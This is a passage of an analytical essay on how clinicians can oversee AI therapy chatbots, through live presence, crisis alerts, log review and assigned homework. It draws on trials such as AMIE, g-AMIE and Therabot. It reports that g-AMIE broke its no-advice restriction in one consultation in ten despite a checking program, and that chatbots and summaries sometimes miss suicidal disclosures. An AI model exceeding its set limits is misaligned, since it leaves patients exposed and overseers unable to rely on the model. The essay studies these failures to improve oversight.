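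The clinician also knows the patient. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), an evaluation of how models respond to questions about eating disorders, notes that users may hide their condition or give misleading information to stay anonymous. A request for a low-calorie meal plan looks innocent unless the reader knows the person asking has anorexia. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who referred to self-harm through a private code of shapes and colours. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not react. A therapist who had learned the code in a session would understand it at once. He would also understand it in a log, so this advantage doesn't depend on timing.

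A clinician who knows what to look for may still miss it. People who work with automated systems tend to accept what the system suggests and discount evidence against it, a habit known as *automation bias*. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

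*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar result from a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made their decisions much more accurate, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been without advice. People deferred more when the output was hard to check, and the AI's explanations did not consistently help. A therapist who has watched a chatbot behave well for ten sessions is in roughly the same position as Dratsch's radiologists after the tenth mammogram.

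The comparison with radiologists is imperfect, because they had to give their own answer and the AI offered them one. A therapist watching a chatbot judges its behaviour instead, and may find it easier to be suspicious. Evidence from ordinary practice is also less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some patients talked to an intake chatbot before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's output from those of doctors who had not. So the doctors did not simply copy the AI, although this result doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

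A reply that misses something important may be harder to catch than one that says something wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which he fails to act because the AI did not prompt him. Goel and colleagues found that inattention was the main source of risk in replies to suicidal people. If a patient mentions in passing that her family would be better off without her, and the model moves on to her sleep, nothing on the screen looks wrong, so the therapist has to notice that the model ignored her remark.

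People can be good at correcting AI output when they have time. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were still especially hard to spot. Reviewers of a note can stop, reread it and compare it with what they remember. In one simulation they took an average of 4.5 minutes per draft. A therapist in a live chat may have only seconds before the patient reads the reply, so this result supports prior approval or careful log review at least as much as having a clinician present.

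These studies concern trust in a machine's suggestions. Neither the mammogram experiment nor the simulated study tested Robert Levenson's separate worry that people tire and lose concentration. Fatigue may matter less for a therapist who joins a chatbot for ten minutes of a session than for someone who watches a screen all afternoon. Colorado's requirement for active participation may help, since a person who has to contribute is less likely to lose concentration than one who only watches.

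### Whether there is time to intervene

Live oversight has an advantage over later review only if the harm would be done before a later reader could act. Many harms are slower than that. If the tool encourages a patient to avoid her sister, the therapist can discuss it at the next session, and growing dependence on the tool takes weeks to develop. Suicide is the main reason a clinician might need to respond within minutes.

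*The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews with 82 patients who came to a psychiatric hospital in Innsbruck after a suicide attempt. The researchers interviewed them within three days of the attempt and asked about two intervals that later accounts often confuse. Among these patients, 47.6% reported ten minutes or less between the first current thought of suicide and the attempt, and 74.4% reported ten minutes or less between the decision and the attempt.

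Other samples give longer intervals, but most are still short:

- Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues, in *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, found a median of 30 minutes among people in India who had attempted suicide. The middle half of the answers ran from 5 minutes to 2 hours.
- Harvard's Means Matter, in *When?*, cites a 2001 study by Simon and colleagues of people who nearly died. Of these, 24% said they had acted less than five minutes after deciding, and another 47% said it had taken an hour or less.
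- *Characteristics of non-fatal self-poisoning in Sri Lanka*, a systematic review, describes one study in which 74% of the acts came within four hours of the decision, and another in which more than half of the participants acted within 30 minutes of an argument.
- ScienceAlert reports a study in which attempters fell into two groups, those who had thought about suicide for less than five minutes and those who had thought about it for more than three hours.

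Everyone interviewed had survived, and the suicidal process may have been different in people who died. The interviewees were also recalling a suicide attempt, often while ashamed or still unwell. Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that survivors may play down or exaggerate what happened, consciously or not. People may also disagree about when a suicidal thought begins, particularly in this sample, where two thirds had attempted suicide before.

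*Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023) also found rapid change, and it did not rely on memory. It followed 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the previous week. Over 42 days they answered questions about their current state, sometimes hours apart and sometimes every ten minutes for an hour. A severe state of suicidal desire lasted an estimated 9.5 hours based on the widely spaced answers but 1.4 hours based on the frequent ones, and suicidal intent passed faster than desire. Even in this group, the most common rating was zero (Harvard University, 2023). The study measured thoughts, not attempts, but it supports the claim that a crisis can rise and pass within a few hours.

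If a patient tells a chatbot that she has decided to kill herself, a therapist who reads the log at the end of the week is too late, and one who reads it the next morning may be too. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a doctor rates every reply from Mo, the company Alan's medical chatbot, within 15 minutes. Even that can be too late, because three quarters of the Innsbruck patients said they had attempted suicide within ten minutes of deciding to.

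But the same figures count against presence as a general safeguard. If crises came at random hours, about one in 200 would begin during a weekly 50-minute session. In Innsbruck, professionals were rarely in contact with patients during the crisis, and Deisenhammer and colleagues concluded that professionals have limited potential to intervene then. More than three quarters of the patients had contact with someone, usually by telephone and usually with a partner, relative or friend. Sixteen told that person that they wanted to die. These contacts did not prevent an attempt, but anyone whom a phone call had stopped from attempting suicide would not have been in the study.

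The short interval before an attempt may also follow a long history of suffering. *Representing suicide*, which draws on interviews, describes attempts as the result of planning and long-standing difficulties. By contrast, 12 participants (80%) in *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients* described a sudden decision. Both can be true of the same person, who may suffer for months and then decide within minutes. A therapist who reads about a patient's hopelessness on Tuesday can't interrupt a decision she makes on Friday, but he may be able to make that decision less likely.

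Later review has the best chance of helping people whose crises last longer, and some of them may be in greater danger. In Innsbruck, patients whose crises lasted more than ten minutes scored higher on suicidal intent. In the Indian sample, those whose crises lasted more than two hours were more likely to have seen a health professional recently. A clinician who is present can help most when a patient decides suddenly, provided that the patient is using the tool while the clinician is there.

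### A trial in which doctors watched every conversation

Brodeur and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, ran a trial that comes close to the arrangement Colorado requires, although it concerned general medicine. They tested AMIE, a conversational system from Google that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic exchanged typed messages with AMIE up to five days before they saw a doctor.

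A different doctor watched each conversation from beginning to end, through a video call in which the patient shared her screen. The patient could not see the doctor but knew that he was there. Seven doctors took turns, and they had instructions to stop the conversation for any of four reasons:

1. The patient might be about to harm herself or someone else.
2. The conversation was causing her significant distress.
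3. The doctor saw a potential for clinical harm.
4. She asked to stop.

As soon as the conversation ended, the doctor spoke with the patient and corrected any errors.

The doctors did not stop any of the 100 conversations. They commented in three, either during the conversation or at the end. One doctor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for saying that the patient still had to have an operation that had already taken place. A doctor who read the transcript and promptly phoned the patient could probably have done the same.

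A hundred conversations are too few to rule out rare harm. When an event doesn't occur in a sample, statisticians estimate its highest plausible rate by dividing three by the sample size. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If one conversation in 1,000 needed stopping, there would be about a 90% chance that a trial of this size included none. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 conversations without a stop.

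The trial is also weak evidence about therapy, since the researchers excluded patients whose main complaint concerned mental health. One such patient was enrolled because her chart listed a different reason for the visit, and the researchers ended her participation when the chat revealed what she wanted to discuss. The patients knew that a doctor was watching, so they may have behaved better, for instance by arguing less with the AI or telling it fewer things they had read online. Because every conversation had an observer, the trial cannot show whether the observers made anyone safer.

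The study does show what live supervision is like when the software works. The doctors described their role as mostly observational, and attention might lapse in that kind of work. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer for the screen sharing, and many needed help to set it up. Brodeur and colleagues call the method resource-intensive but suggest that it could serve as a gold standard for safety oversight. This seems right for an early trial, whose purpose is to find out how a system fails.

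The trial also gives one reason to have a doctor present, which is that a doctor who must be there for the conversation cannot put off reading it. AMIE's transcripts were sent to the doctors whom the patients were about to see, but in 16 of the 60 surveys these doctors completed, they said they had no chance to read the transcript or its summary before the appointment. The researchers attribute this partly to a slow system for sending the files.

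### Protection from keeping the tool off

If a therapist uses an AI treatment tool only in weekly sessions, as Colorado's rule would often require in practice, the tool runs for at most 50 minutes a week and is off for the other 167 hours. A critic can fairly object that almost all the protection comes from the tool being off. On this view, how well therapists notice errors hardly matters, and an outright ban would protect patients nearly as well.

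Supporters of the rule can accept this and reply that abstaining is sensible while nobody knows how often the tools fail. They can point to Greely's demand for evidence first, and to the testing of drugs before doctors prescribe them. This reply is persuasive for an open-ended chatbot that no one has tested on patients.

Caution is a good reason not to leave a patient alone with an untested tool, but it doesn't as easily justify requiring a clinician to be present. Jacobson, who warns against unsupervised AI therapy, says in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences report that the level of oversight should depend on the evidence, and that these systems can already be deployed safely with some human oversight. If a therapist reads the tool's logs each morning, whether caution is still a reason to forbid the tool depends on how much the therapist catches by reading them.

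Abstention also protects the patient only from the tool she gives up. Her suicidal crises will come whether or not she uses the software, and if she opens a general chatbot instead, she may get worse replies. In the test by Stamatis and colleagues, general models produced harmful content on eating disorders at least twice as often as Ash. That comparison comes from Ash's maker and used test prompts, so it can't show how much worse off a particular patient would be. But it does mean the rule's effect on safety depends partly on how many patients switch.

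The argument that failure rates are unknown will also weaken as companies and researchers measure them, though this will require large samples. To show with reasonable confidence that a tool mishandles fewer than one in 100 disclosures of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, researchers would need about 300 such disclosures without a failure. About 1% of the randomly chosen Ash conversations contained such a disclosure, so clinicians would have to read about 30,000 random conversations, 50 times as many as they read in that part of the audit.

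## Reading logs and answering alerts after the exchange

If the therapist is asleep while his patient types on Friday night, he can protect her only through what happens to the conversation afterwards. A full system of log review has five steps:

1. The tool stores the conversation.
2. Software screens it for signs of danger.
3. The software sends alarming passages to a person, who judges whether they are serious.
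4. The therapist reads the other conversations in full, or reads a sample or a summary.
5. If something is wrong, someone contacts the patient.

A tool stores only the conversations that take place in it, so if a patient uses a general chatbot instead, her therapist has no log to read. Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years' experience, told Valley News (2026) that he asks patients who use AI tools to let him know, because "we might be working at cross purposes". He has to rely on what they choose to tell him.

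### Screening for a crisis

Software that screens patients' messages is older than therapy chatbots based on language models. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Cerebral, a telehealth company with more than 200,000 patients. Patients messaged their human clinicians about appointments and medication, and sometimes about wanting to die. Every ten minutes, a program collected the new messages and kept only those that contained at least one of 275 words and phrases common in crises, such as "hopelessness". A statistical model scored these messages by their wording. The program posted the likely crises to a chat channel, where crisis specialists read them.

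In October 2022 patients sent 102,471 messages, of which about one in 180 involved a crisis, which the researchers defined as suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence or self-injury. They report that the system caught 97.5% of these messages and that about two thirds of its alerts were correct. Before Cerebral introduced the system, staff took more than nine hours on average to respond to a message, according to an internal analysis. Afterwards, the median time for a specialist to assess a message was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. Swaminathan and colleagues also cite Crisis Text Line, where a similar system cut the median wait for high-risk texters from eight minutes to three.

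Cerebral's improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. The earlier figure is an average and the later one is a median, so they aren't directly comparable. A few messages left overnight can raise an average a great deal without changing the median. The later figure also measures the time until a specialist had read and labelled the message, and reaching the patient would take longer. Specialists usually labelled an alert within a minute, and nearly all the remaining delay came before the program posted it.

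The 97.5% may be too high as well. The researchers learned of a missed crisis only when another staff member noticed and reported it, and they presumed every other unflagged message was safe. The first filter missed four of the 17 missed crises they examined because the messages used phrases not on its list, including "tired of being alive" and "not exist". A modern language model would probably recognise both phrases, but it could still miss a patient who only hints at a crisis.

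Logs of therapy conversations may be harder to screen than Cerebral's messages, many of which concerned routine matters. In an earlier test by Swaminathan and colleagues, the model wrongly flagged 88% of the harmless messages, many of which came from patients in the week before a crisis. People use a therapy tool to talk about what distresses them, so their logs may look more like that test set than like a month of ordinary messages.

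False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the software seems accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that patients send 10,000 messages, of which 10 express a crisis. The software flags 90% of the crisis messages (its *sensitivity*) and leaves 98% of the other messages unflagged (its *specificity*). It would then raise 9 real alarms and about 200 false ones.

- Real crises flagged: 0.90 × 10 = 9
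- False alarms: 0.02 × 9,990 ≈ 200
- Share of alerts that are real: 9 ÷ 209 ≈ 4%

Whoever answers the alerts opens about 23 of them for each real crisis, and one crisis triggers no alert. Raising specificity to 99.8% would cut false alarms to about 20, and nearly a third of the alerts would be real. Cerebral did better than this example partly because crises made up a larger share of its messages and its word list removed nine tenths of the messages before the model scored any.

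Designers can reduce missed crises by accepting more false alarms. Cerebral's team asked six clinicians, data scientists and business leaders how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis, and settled on 20. That may be reasonable for a team employed to read alerts, but a therapist who gets 20 false alarms between sessions may start to skim them and overlook a real crisis that the software flagged.

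An alert system also detects only the dangers that its designers chose. Cerebral's system covered four. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) describes a filter from the health company Verily that covers more, including eating disorders, psychosis and substance misuse. Verily's team used 1,800 simulated messages that two licensed clinicians had labelled and reviewed. The same paper cites research in which clinicians detected crises only slightly better than chance. If that is right, the clinicians' labels are an uncertain standard for the software, and the person who receives an alert may misjudge it too. No category in Verily's filter covers a chatbot that keeps agreeing that the patient's sister is impossible, so someone has to read the conversation to find that problem.

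*Beyond the Flag* (2026) criticises systems that only answer yes or no. A system that treats every disclosure as an emergency exhausts crisis services and subjects people at low risk to needless intervention, while one that gives every disclosure the same mild response may fail someone in imminent danger. The paper recommends a graded scale instead, but grading may be difficult in the cases where it would be most useful. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found that chatbots' assessments matched experts' reasonably well when risk was very low or very high but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between.

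### Reaching the patient after an alert

*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) suggests that contacting people is a bigger problem than alerting staff. The study tested an escalation system in Sona, a wellness chatbot. In April 2026, participants filled in a depression questionnaire, and the system alerted a team of counsellors if anyone reported thoughts of death or self-harm. In July, a language model also read each transcript after the conversation ended and could alert the team.

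| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants screened | 624 | 650 |
| Participants who triggered an alert | 81 | 172 |
| Average time from alert to first attempt at contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| Participants whom the team reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

The team always started trying to reach people within an hour, but failed to reach most of them. When someone didn't answer the phone, the team emailed crisis resources and called up to three more times over the next three days. In July it also sent text messages, which may partly explain the higher success rate. The July group had more alerts partly because the researchers admitted only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, and partly because they followed participants for 30 days.

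The participants came from online research panels, and the callers were strangers to them. A patient might be more likely to answer a call from her own therapist, but the study didn't test this. Her therapist would also know more about her when deciding what to do if she didn't answer.

That decision can be difficult. Under Sona's protocol, the team could call a patient's emergency contact or ask local services to check on the patient if the patient was in acute danger and the team couldn't confirm their safety. But Nicholas Jacobson told Hepburn, in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, that Therabot's software sometimes flags people who are talking about death with no intention of acting. A therapist who sends the police to such a patient may frighten her badly and lose her trust.

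The language model screened each Sona transcript only after the conversation ended, so a patient who mentioned suicide two minutes into a half-hour conversation would trigger no alert from the model for another 28 minutes. Sona had instructions to respond to direct disclosures and to ask about safety when it detected several warning signs together, but the patient would depend on the chatbot alone until the conversation ended. Screening each message as it arrives would remove this delay, but the model would have less context for judging each one.

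Someone must also be awake to receive the alert. In July, Sona's team provided 24-hour cover five days a week, which a therapist in solo practice could not do. Candido says he is available to patients for emergencies "but not to ask a question", and many therapists would find even that hard if the software raised false alarms. But the number of alerts might be manageable. Conversations produced 50 of Sona's 284 alerts in July. At that rate, a therapist with 30 similar patients would receive about two conversation alerts a month. The therapist could not predict when they would come, so several practices might sensibly share a night team. The team would respond faster than the therapist could, but its members would not know the patient.

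Contact is much quicker when a person is already in the conversation. Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, analysed 169,181 group chats from 2024 at Supportiv, where trained moderators join small groups of people with similar problems. The moderators followed up about 71 seconds after an AI alert. This result supports having a person present when seconds matter, although all the authors are current or former Supportiv employees and the moderators are not licensed therapists.

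It also suggests that people who are present need alerts. In 81% of cases where someone was actively suicidal, the software identified the danger before the moderator did. Moderators watch several people at once, so a therapist with one patient might do better. Still, a therapist who joins a chat without such software may notice danger later than the software would.

None of these studies shows that faster responses prevented suicide attempts. Swaminathan and colleagues leave the effect on hospital visits to future work, and Glasner and colleagues say researchers still need to study how the procedures affect patients. A ten-minute response is plausibly better than a nine-hour one, but nobody has measured by how much.

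### Reading the rest of the log

Most harmful exchanges won't trigger an alert, because the harm is slower or subtler than a crisis. A therapist can find these exchanges by reading the logs, but how many they find depends on how often they read and how much of the logs they cover.

Suppose a therapist reads the log every *T* days and problems arise at random times. The therapist sees a problem almost *T* days late if it arises just after a reading, and almost immediately if it arises just before the next one. The average delay is therefore *T*/2, or 3.5 days for weekly review and 12 hours for daily review.

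Reading logs after the exchange is usually soon enough for slow harms, but not for a crisis. If a crisis lasted ten hours, a weekly reading would have a 6% chance of falling within it, and a daily reading a 42% chance. A therapist who relies on reading alone therefore accepts learning of most crises after they have passed.

A therapist can save time by reading only a sample, but he will miss rare events. Suppose he reads a randomly chosen share *s* of a patient's exchanges, *k* of them are harmful, and he recognises harm whenever he reads it. The chance that he misses any one harmful exchange is 1 − *s*, and the chance that he misses all of them is (1 − *s*)^*k*, so his chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

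| Share read | 1 harmful exchange | 5 harmful exchanges | 20 harmful exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 25% | 25% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is therefore useful for finding faults that a chatbot repeats, but it is a poor way to find isolated incidents. A therapist who reads a tenth of a patient's conversations will probably notice if the model flatters her in 20 of them, but will probably miss a single piece of dangerous advice. The random sample that Grow Therapy's clinical team reads has the same limitation. The company can use it to find common faults in its chatbot, which is valuable, but it offers little protection to any individual patient.

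Instead of choosing conversations at random, a therapist who knows the patient could read those that took place late at night, ran unusually long, or followed a painful session. This should find more problems for the same effort, provided the therapist also reads a few ordinary conversations to test assumptions about where problems occur.

Software can also summarise the log. *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (Wang, Escamilla and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 27 licensed therapists who assign homework. The therapists said it was a strain to piece together journals, mood ratings and questionnaires in the little time before a session. The researchers then built TheraTrack, which uses a language model to summarise these records and links each summary to the original entries. Fourteen therapists tried it and reported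 less mental effort. They used the links to check the summaries, though how much they relied on the AI varied with their experience and how long they had used the tool.

The links let a therapist check what a summary contains, but no link points to what it leaves out. A summary that reads "discussed a conflict with her sister and completed a breathing exercise" could be accurate and still omit the patient's remark that her family would be better off without her. The therapist would have no reason to open the original. Reviewers of speech-recognition notes had the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues studied therapists' experience of the tool in their pilot and did not count omissions.

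If similar models run the chatbot and write the summary, both may miss the remark, so the therapist loses much of the benefit of a second reader. He can reduce this risk by having the summary quote the patient on agreed topics, such as sleep, hopelessness or drinking. He can also read some conversations in full and compare them with their summaries. This takes time, but it is the only way to learn what the summaries tend to omit.

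### Doctors who approved an AI's advice later

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a study from general medicine, tested whether doctors who review an AI's notes make good decisions. The researchers, most of whom work for Google, modified AMIE, the system that doctors watched live in the Boston trial. Their version, g-AMIE, asked patients about their symptoms but could not give *individualised medical advice*, which the researchers defined as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. A second program checked each reply before the patient saw it and rewrote any that broke this rule.

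When g-AMIE had gathered enough information, it ended the conversation and wrote a draft message to the patient and a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan. An experienced doctor later reviewed both alongside the full transcript and could edit them, approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Patients received no diagnosis or plan until a doctor had approved it, so the arrangement combined log review with prior approval.

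The researchers tested it with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, the actors also saw a group of less experienced doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, both working under the same restriction.

| | g-AMIE | Less experienced doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individualised advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
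| First-choice diagnosis correct after review | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Cases in which evaluators rated the overall quality favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The AI did better than the clinicians on most measures, but the clinicians weren't used to the restriction, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The AI also broke its main rule in one in ten consultations, even though a second program checked every reply. A company that promises a therapist that its chatbot will stay within set limits should be able to report how often the chatbot breaks them.

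The results for the human reviewers are more worrying, because their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in fewer than 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. Evaluators approved of the reviewing doctors' decisions in only half of g-AMIE's cases. When they disapproved, it was usually because they thought the doctors had not edited the notes properly. A doctor's approval therefore made someone accountable for the advice without reliably improving it. The reviewers may have had little to add because the AI's diagnoses were already good, and reviewers might have been more useful with a weaker system.

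Doctors spent about 40% less time on review than on a complete consultation by text, which the researchers had timed in an earlier study. The saving is considerable, but review was still slow for a task that its advocates hope will be quick. This may be partly because g-AMIE wrote long notes, which the doctors often shortened.

Evaluators also found that the section of the notes containing the patient's own account was less complete and less readable than the other sections. This matters for therapy because a therapist has little other information, whereas a doctor can often make up for a weak section with an examination or a blood test.

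A more basic reason the arrangement would be hard to copy in psychotherapy is that being asked a good question and hearing an understanding reply are part of the treatment. Medicine can separate asking questions from giving treatment, since describing a cough doesn't cure it. Colorado's definition of therapeutic communication reflects this difference, so a version of g-AMIE that asked about a patient's panic attacks might break the real-time rule even if it gave no advice. The method is a better fit for tasks that can be separated in this way, such as collecting information before a session or drafting next week's exercises.

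### The Therabot trial, in which staff read the replies afterwards

The Therabot trial came closer to therapy and let the AI treat people directly. Michael Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published it in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 received Therabot immediately and the other 104 waited eight weeks (*Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, Psychiatric News, 2025). The software prompted the first group to use it daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for four more.

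After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 in the waiting-list group, and after eight weeks by 7.93 and 4.22, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, but that figure covers only the Therabot group, and people on the waiting list improved too. Comparing Therabot with a waiting list also doesn't show how it compares with a human therapist, or with anything else that gives people daily attention.

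Therabot's replies went straight to the participants, and trained staff reviewed them afterwards. If a reply was inappropriate, staff contacted the participant to correct it. Hepburn describes a classifier that also checked for signs of crisis during the conversation. When it found any, the app displayed a flashing button that connected the participant to emergency services or a crisis line, and a member of the team called or texted. Therabot continued the conversation meanwhile, because Jacobson feared that cutting it off could make things worse.

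According to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct replies, such as medical advice. About 95% of the Therabot group used the chatbot, and they sent an average of 260 messages each. Staff therefore stepped in less than once per 900 messages.

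This is the most direct evidence that later review can work with an AI that treats people. Reviewers found bad replies after they had been sent and acted on them. However, the 28 contacts don't show how many problems the reviewers missed, or whether participants would have done worse without review. The trial compared Therabot with a waitlist, so it doesn't show whether log review works better or worse than live participation. A participant could also have acted on bad medical advice before anyone corrected it.

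An ordinary practice may not be able to match this monitoring. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* (2025) reports that Jacobson personally monitored all the messages, and notes that this would be hard to do on a large scale. Participants used Therabot for an average of about six hours each, or more than 600 hours in total. That produced far more text than a therapist could read between appointments, even though reading is faster than typing.

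The readers were also unusually well prepared. They had built the chatbot and knew how it tended to fail, and monitoring it was part of their job. Treating therapists may know little about the model and may not notice when the company changes it. They may start by reading everything, then read less after two months of finding nothing alarming. The trial lasted eight weeks, so the researchers had little time to lose interest.

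The Therabot team had to judge messages from people it had never treated, and only about 27% of participants were receiving other treatment when the trial began. A therapist who reads his own patient's log also has the advantage of knowing her, so he can connect it with what she said in their last session and discuss it with her in the next. Heinz describes a future patient who leaves a session with an assignment and has a chatbot to guide her through it. A between-session tool would work this way, but the trial did not test this use, and in August 2026 Therabot was still available only in research studies.

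### Whether patients hold back

Log review works only if patients are honest with the tool, and they may not be if their therapist reads everything. A patient might want to complain about her therapist, or rehearse how to tell him that she has started drinking again. If she knows he will read the log, she may leave these things out or take them to a general chatbot. The log would then look reassuring because the worrying material was missing.

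Some patients might not mind their therapist reading their logs. Jacobson told Hepburn that Therabot's participants "felt like they could let their guards down" because they knew it would not judge them, even though they had agreed to let the researchers monitor their messages. Liran also cites survey data suggesting that many people are comfortable telling sensitive things to an AI, which they describe as patient and non-judgmental. But the researchers monitoring Therabot were strangers whom the participants would never have to face. Patients may find it easier to let a researcher read about a relapse than to let their therapist read about it. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients to private or shared logs and comparing what they disclose.

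Complete privacy would make escalation harder. Supportiv collects no identifying information, which may help people speak freely. But when someone is actively suicidal, its moderators can only talk to them and redirect their screen to a list of crisis services. Sona's team had participants' phone numbers and emergency contacts, and had told participants in advance that someone would call if their answers raised concerns. Some participants may have hidden suicidal thoughts to avoid that call, and the study could not measure how many did.

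As a middle course, the therapist could see alerts and a summary by default, and open the full text only with the patient's agreement or in an emergency. This would protect some of the patient's privacy while still allowing the therapist to act. But the therapist would rely more on the software to pick out what matters, and it can miss crises and produce incomplete summaries. A patient with a history of sudden suicidal crises might reasonably let the therapist read more than a patient who is practising conversation skills would.

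People other than the therapist may also read the logs, such as Grow Therapy's clinical team or, at other companies, contractors working at night. Patients should know who these readers are before they start typing. Heinz told Valley News that only approved researchers see Therabot's study conversations and that his team has never used them to train the model. He also said that removing names would not make the conversations anonymous, because someone could probably identify people from what they wrote. A more complete log is more useful to the therapist but would do more harm if it leaked. In a 2025 survey by the American Psychological Association, two thirds of psychologists named data breaches as a worry about AI.

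### Who is liable for an unread log or alert

Suppose a patient writes on Friday night that she wants to die, the software alerts her therapist, and he does not look at the alert until Tuesday. If she harms herself on Saturday, she or her family may sue. In the United States, a person suing a clinician for negligence generally has to show that the clinician owed the patient a duty of care, that he fell short of what a reasonable professional would have done, and that this failure caused the harm.

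A treating therapist owes his patient a duty of care. Candido describes it as a "fiduciary responsibility" to act in the patient's interests and says that an app has none. It is less clear what a reasonable professional would do with a chatbot's log. Glasner and colleagues note that there are no established best-practice standards for handling crises in generative AI tools, so a court would have little to compare the therapist's conduct with. It would probably look at what he had promised, what the product's instructions required and what similar therapists did.

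A therapist would probably find it hardest to defend ignoring an alert, because he had received a warning about a specific danger to a specific patient. His fault is more debatable if he left a log unread but received no alert. He could argue that the log resembles a diary the patient keeps at home, which no therapist has to inspect. The patient could reply that he assigned the tool, had access to the log and let her believe he was reading it. The outcome might depend on what he told her at the beginning about whether he would read it.

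If the software fails to send an alert, the company that made it is a more obvious defendant, but the therapist might still have to explain why he chose that product and relied on it. In Colorado, the act's clause on technological defects probably wouldn't shield him. Responsibility is harder to divide if the company's reviewers saw the conversation and wrongly decided it was harmless. The therapist may never have known there was anything to check.

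A patient who sues may have to prove that reading the logs promptly would have changed the outcome. This could be difficult because Sona's counsellors failed to reach most of the people they called, so a defendant could argue that his call would have gone unanswered too.

The uncertainty could discourage the oversight that patients need. Therapists who fear liability for unread logs may prefer a tool that gives them no access, since they can't be blamed for ignoring logs they couldn't see. A rule permitting asynchronous oversight could remove this incentive by requiring access and setting deadlines for reading, such as one working day for ordinary logs and a few minutes for alerts, with a named person on duty at night. Therapists would then know what they had to do, and patients would know whether anyone would read a late-night message before morning.

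## Periodic check-ins and clinician-directed homework

A therapist can do much of the supervision before the patient opens the tool. At a Tuesday session, for example, he and the patient choose an exercise, and he decides what the software may do and when she should stop. She does the exercise on Wednesday and Thursday, and they go over it at their next session. If a week seems too long to leave her alone with it, he can schedule a check-in for Friday. He doesn't see her exchanges with the tool as they happen and may read little of the log, so her protection depends mostly on how well he has defined the task.

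The review at the next session is also part of the treatment. Sabet-Sharghi treats whatever a patient brings back from an AI tool as material to question, refine or discard. He corrects distortions and slows the patient down where the AI moved too fast. But he learns about a bad reply only if the patient shows it to him or he reads it himself, and by then the patient may have believed it for days.

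This kind of oversight suits some problems better than others. Liran lists anxiety disorders, mild to moderate depression, insomnia and chronic pain among the conditions that AI tools suit. Treatment for these often includes skills that patients have to practise, so a therapist can describe a good exercise beforehand. This is harder for grief or a failing marriage, because neither the therapist nor the patient knows what will matter a few days later.

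### An exposure exercise for panic disorder

People with panic disorder often fear their own bodily sensations. They may take dizziness as a sign that they are about to faint, or a racing heart as the start of a heart attack. *Interoceptive exposure*, such as breathing fast to bring on dizziness, lets them test whether the feared event follows.

Software has supported this exercise for years. *Evaluating a Hybrid Web-Based Training Program for Panic Disorder and Agoraphobia* describes GET.ON Panic, a six-session online course with an app that helps patients plan, carry out and evaluate exposure exercises. A trained coach spends 20 to 30 minutes writing feedback after each session. The coach follows a manual and concentrates on keeping the patient motivated, while the course provides the treatment.

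If a language model guides the exercise, the therapist has to specify more, because nobody has written the model's replies in advance. For the patient with panic attacks, the assignment might look like this:

1. The therapist checks for medical reasons to avoid fast breathing, such as heart disease or epilepsy, and does the exercise with her once during the session.
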